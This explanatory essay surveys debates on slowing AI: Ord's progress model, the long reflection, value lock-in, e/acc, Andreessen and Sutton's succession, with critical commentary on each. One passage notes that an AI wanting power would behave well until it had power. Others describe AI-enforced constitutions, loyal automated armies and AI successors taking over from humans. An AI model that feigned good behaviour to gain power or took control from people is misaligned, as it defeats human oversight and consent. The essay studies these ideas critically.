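| A century ahead, end date fixed | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | – | 200 |
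| A century ahead, end comes sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | – | 140 |
| A century behind, end date fixed | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | 110 |
| A century behind, end comes later | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 160 |

If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a century replaces a century at the present level with one at the final level. For a small shift, the gain is roughly (final value − present value) × years advanced. If the end also comes a century earlier, the civilization just loses a century at the present level, or roughly the present value × years advanced. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

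Which case applies depends on what finally ends human history. The death of the sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would come at the same time however fast science advanced. Resource exhaustion or a war fought with weapons that science made possible would probably come sooner if science went faster. In the extreme case, some technology always destroys its inventors shortly after they discover it, and faster research only brings the discovery forward. Someone who expects superintelligence to be this technology should see every year of delay as an extra year of human life on Earth, even if nobody uses the year to make anything safer.

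Ord thinks economists have mostly overlooked this because they often assume an endless future. If the future has no end, faster progress can't bring the end closer, so it always looks like a gain. Some economists also discount the future, but then the case for faster progress rests partly on impatience. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that the historical evidence for progress can't settle the matter, because two centuries of longer and richer lives are little evidence of whether the same progress will also end humanity sooner. He doesn't claim that progress is bad, or that either kind of ending is more likely.

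Even when the end date is fixed, advancing progress usually compares poorly with preventing catastrophe, because the value of advancing progress doesn't grow with the length of the future. Ord calculates that in a million-year future spent mostly at a high plateau, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term. He thinks the advancement might take about a year's work from everyone alive, and that the improvement in survival seems much easier to achieve.

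A permanent speed-up would have much larger effects. If people learned to achieve in 100 years what would otherwise take 101, and kept up that pace, they would be 10 years ahead after a thousand years and 100 years ahead after ten thousand. If this also brought forward the end of a million-year future, humanity would lose about 10,000 years at the average level of value. If the end date were fixed, the speed-up would be a gain as long as life at the end was better than average. But Ord suspects that most apparent speed-ups are advancements, because someone else would have made the same discovery later. Hastening superintelligence is probably an advancement too, if Bostrom was right that somebody will eventually build it.

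Even if faster progress brings humanity's end closer, it can still be good if it lets humanity skip some danger. Bostrom makes this kind of argument about nanotechnology, saying that an early superintelligence would spare humanity years of exposure to other risks. Ord points out that natural disasters pose little extinction risk, so faster progress can't do much good by protecting us from those alone.

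Advancing some kinds of progress more than others can also help. Defensive technology and collective wisdom might make a catastrophe less likely, and moral progress might improve our values before lock-in, after which nobody can change them for a very long time. But if advancing everything is harmful while advancing these parts is good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be more harmful than advancing everything. Ord accepts that this might be a reason to delay some science and technology while moral and institutional progress continue.

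### Tiny probabilities and possible people

Bostrom wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of colonization outweighs any effect on its timing. Many people distrust this reasoning because a fanatic could justify almost any act by claiming that it raises humanity's chance of reaching the stars by one in a trillion. Nobody could check the claim, and the potential benefit is so large that the calculation would still favor the act.

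This is a good reason to be suspicious of somebody who makes such a claim about his own career. It is a weaker objection to slowing AI worldwide, which might plausibly change the risk by a percentage point or more. The argument doesn't depend on colonizing space either. If humanity never leaves Earth and ten billion people live in each century for the next million years, there will be 10¹⁴ lives, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save a trillion of them on average. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, so a delay that cut the risk by one point would save about 1,600 times as many lives as it lost. Even if superintelligence would have given each of those 620 million another thousand years, the delay would save about 160 times as many years of life as it lost.

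Someone who thinks humanity will probably last only a few more centuries can reject these numbers. But the argument for haste on the person-affecting view also multiplies a small chance of living to see the colonization of space by an enormous number of years. Anyone who refuses to bet on small chances of vast rewards should distrust both arguments.

Whether the trillion people count at all is harder to settle. A woman of seventy who dies during the delay could reasonably say that it deprived her of centuries of life, and asking her to give that up for people who may never exist can seem plainly unjust. A defender of the impersonal view would answer that a world full of happy people is still better than an empty one. The person-affecting view also awkwardly implies that the end of humanity would not be regrettable if everyone now alive freely chose to have no children and died content.

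One compromise is to give possible people less weight than actual people. In the example with a million years on Earth, if a possible life counted for 1% of an actual one, the benefit of a ten-year delay would still outweigh the present deaths by about 16 to 1. The present deaths would outweigh the benefit only if a possible life counted for less than about 1/1,600 of an actual one.

But the woman might reject the weighing altogether and say that her claim not to be left to die takes priority over any number of people who have no claims, just as a hospital may not kill one patient to save five. *Astronomical Waste* offers little to someone with this view. Bostrom says only that mixed ethical views might or might not support his conclusion, depending on what they add to utilitarianism. Ord likewise says that his curves leave out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as personal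 freedoms or unbreakable rules.

### Does slowing down lower the risk?

These calculations show how much safety a delay must add to be worthwhile, but slowing down might add none. If superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever someone builds it, even a million years of waiting would be wasted. Yudkowsky believed something like this in 1996.

Slowing down might even raise the risk. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when people can already build weapons that could destroy civilization but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk at first. On the impersonal view, survival matters so much that a slowdown would be worth almost any number of lost galaxies if it made AI safer, but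 would be a terrible mistake if it prolonged the dangerous period.

A delay might also never end. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a ban that forever kept humanity from most of what it could achieve would itself be an existential catastrophe. If a ban has a 2% chance of becoming permanent in this way and lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it does more harm than good on this view. Supporters of a ban might reply that people could still flourish for a very long time without superintelligence, so humanity would lose much less from a permanent ban.

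The effect of a delay depends mostly on how people use it. Researchers could spend ten years learning how to check an AI system's goals before launch, or companies could spend them stockpiling chips while almost nobody worked on safety. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument and wants to know whether to slow down therefore has to study the state of alignment research and the danger from other weapons, and can mostly ignore the loss from settling space later.

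## The proposal for a long reflection before irreversible steps

The most ambitious plan for using extra time is the long reflection, a period of centuries or more in which humanity works out what is worth doing before it takes any irreversible steps. Its best-known advocates, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, want time for much more than safety research, because a society that has made its machines safe still has to decide what to do with them.

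### Ord's three stages and MacAskill's version

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's long-term future into three stages:

1. Humanity reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low.
2. It reflects at length on what kind of future would be best.
3. It acts on the answer, for example by settling other galaxies.

Security comes first because a catastrophe would end the reflection.

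*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages on the idea. Ord guesses that the long reflection, his second stage, should last centuries or more. Most of life and most kinds of progress would continue during it, and he compares it to the Renaissance. People wouldn't have to finish reflecting before they did anything, but they should be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming for before each bold step that they might be unable to reverse.

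Ord suggests minimizing lock-in as a guiding principle. Applied strictly, this would keep every option open, even the option for humanity to end itself. But Ord points out that some options close off nearly all the others, so it can make sense to restrict those. He would rather delay such choices or require a large supermajority for them than forbid them forever.

In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He compared this to thinking for a while before choosing a career. A career takes about 80,000 working hours. If civilization lasts a billion years, then 10,000 years is the same fraction of its future as 48 minutes is of a career. In another interview he suggested a million years, which would be like spending two working weeks on the choice.

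MacAskill wants so much time because intelligent and well-meaning people have been badly wrong about ethics. Aristotle thought hard about how to live and still defended slavery, because it allowed some people to have good things. MacAskill infers that we probably believe something just as terrible. In 2000, Yudkowsky used much the same observation to argue for hurrying towards a wiser mind. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell even obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them offer arguments and let people judge, and people might hand over decisions gradually, over a very long time.

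It was long unclear whether the reflection should come before or after superintelligence. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2026) argued that people are too flawed to build powerful AI and need a very long time to correct themselves. In the comments, he asked Ord which order Ord had meant. Ord replied that he had pictured the reflection coming before superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. Ord added that humanity could develop narrower and safer tools in the meantime. But MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines a viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be, and presents it as something to aim for during the transition to superintelligence.

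The pace depends heavily on whether the long reflection comes before or after superintelligence. Someone who wants to reflect afterwards can consistently want superintelligence soon, but reflecting first would mean a delay that outlasts everybody now alive, unless the narrower tools greatly extend their lives. That delay is very hard to justify on the person-affecting view, and the case for it rests almost entirely on the size of the future at stake.

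### How values could become permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that values could stop changing even though they always have changed, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Rulers have been unable to fix the future because they die, can't choose the next generation's values and can't build institutions that reliably follow their wishes. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all of these limits.

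He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Society can keep changing after a lock-in. If one country came to dominate the world, its government might later change beyond recognition, but the future could still be very different from one in which a rival had won.

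Finnveden and his co-authors describe how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely, and MacAskill summarizes the steps:

- Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- Give that system control of the robots and AI systems that make up the army and police, or build them all to obey the constitution.
- Store copies of it in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
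- Reload the original regularly and use it to check whether later versions have drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes the possibility that both countries later regret such a treaty but can't leave it.

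A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order or change sides. An automated army would not refuse if its makers had designed it for total loyalty. Death also limits a dictator's rule, but MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

Lock-in could also happen without a tyrant. Max Planck thought that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones have better views. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might end it unintentionally, and so might companies that build AI systems to share the moral opinions of their time. People might also alter their own minds so that nothing could shake their faith or party loyalty, and others might feel pressure to do the same to prove their sincerity.

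Rapid economic growth could determine who makes the irreversible choices. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and one is a step ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, an economy's size after t steps is eᵗ, and the leader is always about 2.7 times as large as the follower. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which growth keeps accelerating and the size is e^(t²). The leader is then e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), times as large, which is about 20 times after the follower's first step and 150 times after its second. In practice the follower might copy the leader's technology and catch up, but it would have little time to do so.

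A temporary advantage might also be enough to cause lock-in. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for how short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. For example, a government that was secure for ten years could use that time to develop the means of staying in power for another fifty.

MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. He gives more than even odds that, if humans died out, another species on Earth would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On those figures, that region would stay empty in at most about a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as we are on average, preventing extinction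 would be worth about 75% less than it first appears, and the values that guide our own civilization would matter more by comparison. He presents these odds as his own, and they are little more than hunches.

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality produces stable values. Cities and companies can outlive everyone in them, but their values change a lot, and software decays even though anyone can copy it perfectly. He thinks permanent values would require one power to take over the world, and he considers the usual scenario for this, a sudden leap by a single AI, unlikely. This is a good objection to the claim that immortality is enough to keep values stable. But the constitution scheme depends on consulting a saved copy of the original, and a company has no such copy of its founder. Whether the scheme would work is uncertain, because the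 stored original would have to judge situations its makers had never imagined.

### Why a fast transition makes lock-in more likely

All of these technologies could also arrive during slow progress, but a fast transition would give people less time to notice what was happening and stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from growth rates to argue that a century of technical change could happen within a decade. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research. Once AI does about as much research as humans, total research effort starts to grow at closer to the AI rate.

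They expect mathematics and computer science to accelerate most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to accelerate least. If they are right, software for watching a population might improve faster than the treatments that make people want to build AI quickly.

Institutions would mostly keep their old speed. The FDA has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 it held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology moved ten times as fast, a month's wait would hold up as much progress as a ten-month wait does now. Robert F. Kennedy wrote after the Cuban Missile Crisis that if the people handling it had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

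MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly recommend preparation, and they don't say that faster change is worse in itself. They want countries to start designing rules for digital minds and for property in space, and to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries. They also warn against leaving every problem to a future superintelligence, since some chances will disappear before it arrives. For example, countries may find it easier to agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead. Their argument supports doing this work early, and perhaps slowing down if it isn't finished, but it doesn't show that anyone should wait for centuries.

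### Would the reflection need a world government?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that the plan would create what it is supposed to prevent. He argues that when many people make similar small choices at the same time, these add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. Nobody decided to rebuild whole cities around the car, for example, but undoing that now would be ruinously expensive. Stopping all such change for centuries would require much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

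He adds that people who grew up under this government would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad consensus, a small group could block the decision every time, and the reflection might last forever.

MacAskill has acknowledged part of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox. We may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He has suggested, for instance, international norms against any one country becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. In his 2022 post, Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to do this might lock in its own values, and that MacAskill hadn't considered the danger. Hanson also doubts that deliberation by experts has done much to change values in the past.

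Ord replied in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that Hanson was attacking a straw man. He and MacAskill had proposed delaying radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, not banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Ord also doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection, because philosophy, politics and religion have produced great moral progress over three thousand years without one.

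Limiting the restrictions to two or three prohibitions answers the charge that the world would stand still, and these would be far easier to police than the whole of culture. But if ordinary change continues, values will keep shifting for reasons that have nothing to do with reflection, such as which groups have the most children or the strongest armies. MacAskill worries about this and says a completely hands-off approach would let the most powerful ideologies win. The more of this change anyone tries to prevent, the closer they come to the authority that Hanson fears. Hanson minds such change less. He has written that he would prefer an unregulated economy of copied human minds to an endless reflection, though many people who share his doubts about world government would disagree.

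Felix Stocker raised a related difficulty before Hanson did, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. According to *Long reflection*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objects that humanity almost certainly can't reach existential security without making large, irreversible decisions about matters like global governance and the enhancement of human minds. Those decisions were supposed to wait for the reflection. MichaelA takes some comfort from this, because a humanity that had made itself safe would probably have learned to restrain reckless actors along the way. Ord accepts that putting security first is a simplification, but he still thinks we should deal with current dangers before settling down to think.

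Lukas Gloor, whose main concern is preventing terrible futures, doubts that the prospect of reflection offers much protection, because a world run by careful people who were willing to change their minds would already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from worlds where events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. He sees this as a reason to work on the worst risks now instead of trusting wiser descendants to deal with them.

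### A conservative case for gradual change

Some people want to slow AI development without planning for the next ten thousand years. Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, argued for this in an essay for the magazine *Persona*. He had heard a senior government adviser describe the conservative approach to AI as letting the technology spread and then passing laws against specific harms as they appeared. Littlejohn thought the adviser was treating society like software, in which a later update can fix any mistake.

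Littlejohn appeals to Edmund Burke, the critic of the French Revolution, who thought institutions were far easier to break than to rebuild. He also cites the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker, who told the church reformers of his day that the burden of proof lay with whoever wanted to replace something already in force. Littlejohn concludes that AI companies have to justify what they bring into people's lives, especially machines that imitate personal relationships, and that their critics don't have to prove harm first.

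Littlejohn doesn't expect to stop AI. He quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi on why slowing a trend can be worthwhile even if it can't be stopped: "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". A town that loses its main employer's jobs over thirty years can retrain its young people and let the older ones retire, but it may never recover if those jobs go in three. Littlejohn therefore welcomes talk of pacing AI, but he wants the pace to depend on how well society copes as well as on how the models behave.

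Unlike the long reflection, this case for slowness requires no world authority or agreement about the ultimate good, and it would justify delays of years or decades. Burke would probably have been appalled by a project to determine the purpose of civilization. Littlejohn hopes to use the extra time to preserve what people have learned about human nature over five thousand years, while MacAskill suspects that some of those lessons are as wrong as Aristotle's view of slavery.

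The burden of proof can also protect bad arrangements. Slavery had lasted for millennia, and its defenders could have quoted Hooker to the abolitionists. The adviser had a point too, since people often learn what a technology does only by using it. Littlejohn's argument is most convincing for changes that would be hard to undo, such as a generation of children growing up with artificial companions, and much less convincing for a new tool that a hospital could stop using next month.

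### How long is enough?

Ord now says the reflection should ideally last thousands of years, and at most millions, because a longer delay would put galaxies out of reach. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the minimum. More than two thousand years passed between Aristotle's defense of slavery and its abolition in most of the world, but for most of that time very few people had the education or the freedom to argue about it. Billions of educated people might correct a similar mistake much sooner.

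Ord would consider the reflection successful if it produced a consensus that we would expect people in a thousand years to share, rather than a truce that reflects who happens to be powerful. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the right answer, if there is one. If they didn't, he would begin to doubt that there was one. He would then consider a compromise, perhaps one in which different parts of civilization pursue different values, or each person gets an equal share of the universe to trade.

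Lock-in also produces consensus. A population whose rulers had designed it to agree with them would pass Ord's test. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if people were free to dissent and came to it from different starting points. One safeguard would be to let several societies reflect separately and compare their conclusions, though they would have to stay separate for a very long time.

A commenter on Dai's post compared reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. Someone might quickly find 2 and 7, search for another hundred years without success, and wrongly conclude that the remaining number was prime. Another commenter replied that a number has definite factors whether or not anyone finds them, but there may be no right values apart from those that a good process of reflection leads to. If so, reflection can't miss the answer in the same way, but people still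 have to use the values they already have to decide which process is good.

Ord's rule about irreversible steps makes the problem easier, because humanity only has to establish that it knows enough for the next step, not that its reflection is complete. A new malaria drug needs far less reflection than a superintelligence. But somebody still has to judge when we know enough. Dai lists overconfidence in our own philosophical and strategic skill among human flaws, so he worries that people might end the reflection early because they all felt sure they were ready.

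## Effective accelerationism and the welcome of AI successors

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose members want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. It took shape on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder was known only as Beff Jezos until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon wanted humanity to trust the competition and trial and error that had brought it this far, whereas MacAskill and Ord wanted it to think for centuries before taking irreversible steps.

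Accelerationists and their allies often mix three independent arguments: one about physics, one about patients who die waiting for cures, and one about machines that would deserve to take over from us. The last two conflict, since the patients presumably don't want to be replaced.

### The argument from thermodynamics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) begins with physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organizes itself when something keeps supplying it with energy. England proposed that matter driven by an outside source of free energy (energy that can do work), such as sunlight, can drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. He called this "dissipative adaptation". Giving off heat raises entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out.

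The idea builds on a formula that the chemist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is a constant of nature. If ΔS is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. A change that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very hard to undo, so matter can get stuck in arrangements it reached this way.

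Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Living things do this well and make copies of themselves that do it too. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy, and companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale. Jezos and bayeslord want to help this process along and follow what they call the "will of the universe". According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, this principle is at the core of the movement.

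Crooks's formula doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it compares a process only with its own reverse. To compare two different futures, we also need to know the energy of each and how easily matter can get there, as England and two colleagues explained in a 2016 paper. Thermodynamics also can't be used to predict how fast a change will happen. At room temperature graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds last for billions of years. Even if the universe did favor superintelligence, we couldn't tell from the physics whether to expect it in ten years or ten million.

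It certainly wouldn't show whether sooner is better. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step, and the e/acc notes are a clear example. A reader who commented on them imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. Even if his account of the nitrogen cycle were accurate, she would still want the treatment.

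The case for effective accelerationism also switches between two measures. In its account of physics, life turns free energy into entropy, but in its account of the movement's aims, civilization turns free energy into "utility". If entropy were the goal, human beings would hardly matter, since the sun releases energy about twenty trillion times as fast as our civilization uses it. A universe full of conscious, flourishing minds is a respectable goal, but people have to defend it with ordinary moral arguments.

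The notes contain a better argument, based on variety. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population faster when its members differ more. Suppose an industry starts with companies of equal size, and half of them double every year while the other half quadruple. In the first year, the industry grows by a factor of 3. The fast growers then make up two thirds of it, so in the second year it grows by a factor of about 3.3, although no company has changed what it does. If every company had tripled each year, the factor would have stayed at 3. Jezos and bayeslord infer that regulators who make everyone behave alike slow improvement. They add that no planner understands a complex society well enough to steer it.

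This is a good reason to let many companies try many things when failures hurt mainly those who fail, but not when an accident could harm everyone. If a hundred laboratories each run an independent 1% risk of destroying humanity, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Fitness in Fisher's sense also means only success at multiplying, so a parasite such as a tapeworm can be very fit.

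### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) lists Beff Jezos first among his patron saints, but his own argument is about saving human lives. He insists that machines work for us and that we will always be their masters. The founders of e/acc, by contrast, have no particular allegiance to biological life.

Andreessen sees AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them.

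His best precedent is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that whoever introduces a technology should first show that it is safe, for stopping most of the reactors that the United States could have built. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths, mostly by reducing air pollution from coal. More reactors would probably have prevented more deaths, which matter as much as deaths from a reactor accident even though nobody can identify the victims.

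So caution can kill, in the sense that people die who would otherwise have lived, but that doesn't make it murder. Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to walk past while he drowns. The philosopher James Rachels challenged this in 1975 with the case of two men who each want a young cousin dead for his inheritance. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two seem equally wicked. But both men wanted the boy to die, whereas people who want to slow AI don't want anyone to die of cancer.

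Andreessen's accusation has more force against a government ban than against a company's voluntary restraint. A company that decides not to build a powerful system is at worst failing to save people. Investors do the same whenever they turn down a medical start-up, and nobody calls them murderers. A government that forbids the company to build the system is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard. That is harder to excuse than doing nothing, and it could be a terrible wrong if the lifeguard would have reached the swimmer safely.

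But holding back a rescuer can be right when the rescue would endanger other people. Philippa Foot, who did much to start the modern debate about killing and letting die, described rescuers driving to save five people from the tide. The only road is narrow, and another person is trapped on it. Foot thought the rescuers may not run over that person, even though the five will drown if they stop. If AI might kill people, a government that stops it is closer to a police officer who stops an ambulance from racing through a crowded market.

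Andreessen could reject the distinction and say that every preventable death counts the same, whoever causes it. He would then have to compare the deaths AI might prevent with the deaths it might cause. He doesn't attempt this, and he lists "existential risk" among the names for what he calls a long campaign of demoralization. Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives AI could end. Bostrom attempted such a comparison in 2026.

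Fortune also asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. A few people would, but most proposals to slow AI apply to the most capable general systems. A program that predicts protein shapes can help find drugs without being able to run a company or an army. If many of the cures could come from programs like that, slowing the most capable general systems would cause fewer deaths than Andreessen supposes. He might answer that general systems will find cures that narrow ones can't, though nobody knows how many.

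### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks we should welcome succession, in which AI systems replace humans as the main holders of power and carriers of intelligence. Jack Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, summed up Sutton's position as "It's not Us VS The Machines, it's Us THEN The Machines".

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

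1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The fourth is open to doubt, because physicists don't generally rule countries, and a very intelligent machine might not want power. When Sutton defended AI autonomy at a 2023 event, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas liked his ecological view of technology. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he added that this view fits badly with equating intelligence with dominance, since bacteria thrive in real ecosystems without being intelligent.

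Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that succession will happen eventually. Death is inevitable too, but people still try to delay it and care deeply about how it comes. Sutton needs a further reason to welcome succession, and he offers one from "the point of view of the universe". On his account, dust became stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which copies itself without understanding how it works. Life is now producing designed things that can themselves design others. He thinks we should be proud of this, and that we can choose to see the machines as our offspring. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) still called for people to embrace this step with courage and pride.

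Sutton's contrast between copying and design fits today's AI poorly. Engineers write the training procedure, but training produces the network that does the thinking, and the engineers can't read most of what is in it. Parents are in much the same position with a child, except that we have long experience with human beings.

Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He also compared Sutton's openness to change with that of a Russian in the early 1900s who knew that the tsar was failing. That Russian should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before joining their revolution. Patel wanted people to give AI systems good values, much as parents try to teach their children good values without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that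 everyone can accept, and thought it rather aggressive to insist that the future should go one's own way.

But he also said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed. This condition would rule out nearly every quick route to succession, because most people have not agreed to give up control of the world. A company that gave it away on their behalf would be imposing its vision of the future on everyone else.

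### What would make a successor worthy?

Daniel Faggella, an American writer on AI, calls a machine a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He opposes a race to build it and has called for international coordination, because he thinks a race would probably produce something unworthy.

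Consciousness matters because a civilization of machines without it might build wonders that no one enjoys. Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. Jezos and bayeslord say we need not worry about "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones would outcompete them, but they give no evidence for this. Chess programs, which few people believe to be conscious, have beaten every human champion for two decades. If consciousness uses energy and gives no advantage, competition would remove it.

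Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious. On some theories, a program is conscious if it processes information in the right way, whatever hardware it runs on. Integrated information theory instead makes consciousness depend on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have almost none even while perfectly simulating a human brain. Asking the machine doesn't help much, because a system trained on human writing may be repeating the descriptions of inner life it was trained on. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have suggested keeping an AI away from such descriptions and seeing whether it comes up with ideas like the soul or an afterlife on its own. Passing this test would be impressive, but a machine that failed it could still feel pain.

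It is also hard to check whether an AI has good values. One that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it had that power. And if its values differ from ours, we need a way to tell whether it has moved past our mistakes or just cares about something worthless. Yudkowsky's early urgency about reaching the Singularity depended on ignoring this difficulty.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a future in human hands is worth 1, a future under a worthy successor is worth 3, a future under an unworthy one is worth nothing, and a given machine has a 25% chance of being worthy. Handing over at once is worth 0.75 on average, less than the 1 from keeping control. If people instead waited for a perfect test, handed over only to a machine that passed, and otherwise kept control, the average would be 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1, or 1.5. So even someone who thinks a future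 under machines might be worth three times as much as a human one should wait for the test, unless waiting would itself lose a great deal of value.

There may also be room for both humans and machines. With billions of galaxies in reach, machines could have nearly all of them while humans kept the Earth. Children normally share the world with their parents for decades, and very few parents would be proud of children who killed them for their property. Anyone who thinks humans should step aside entirely has to explain why machines must have the Earth too.

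### The handoverism dispute of 2026

In late 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue about a less drastic idea, that humans might do better if well-designed AI systems ran their institutions. Critics called it "handoverism". The blogger Scott Alexander defends it in *Against Against Handover* and distinguishes it from successionism, in which AIs kill humans or override their interests. He thinks successionism is very bad. Handoverists put human interests first and think that trustworthy AIs in control might serve those interests.

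Alexander's most persuasive example is about coups. Like MacAskill, he worries that a would-be dictator could use machines to replace the people who might refuse to obey him. Requiring three officials to approve every order is not a sufficient safeguard, because those three can conspire. So he suggests building military AIs that care about democracy itself and obey no particular person or group. He admits that this is a kind of handover, since the government would ultimately depend on the machines' values. His proposal is also close to the constitution scheme MacAskill described, but with a purpose most people would support.

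His bolder proposal is a constitutional amendment that would let an AI run for president. He asks why voters should reject a candidate for being made of silicon if it shares more of their views and is wiser, kinder and more honest than the others. He thinks of the state as a service provider, and we already let machines provide many services.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, attacks the idea of AI successors in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on a lecture at Harvard. The title refers to a belief that he says people in the industry mostly whisper, that humans will inevitably lose their position as the world's main actors. This could happen without any machine rebelling. If human managers only slow companies down, the owners of every competing company will have a strong incentive to remove them. Each decision could be sensible by itself, yet together they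 could leave people very comfortable but no longer in control.

Ball argues that the right to direct one's own life never depended on being the wisest, and that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbor has better judgement. He doesn't claim that humans will always be better at running things, and he admits he finds it hard to describe how people could stay in charge alongside vastly more intelligent machines.

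Alexander is right that voters shouldn't care what a good president is made of. But they can vote a president out after four years and dismiss a service provider, while it isn't clear who could dismiss an army of machines that had decided what democracy requires. People can try a handover they can reverse, but an irreversible one calls for the same caution as any other lock-in, however kind the machines seem at the time.

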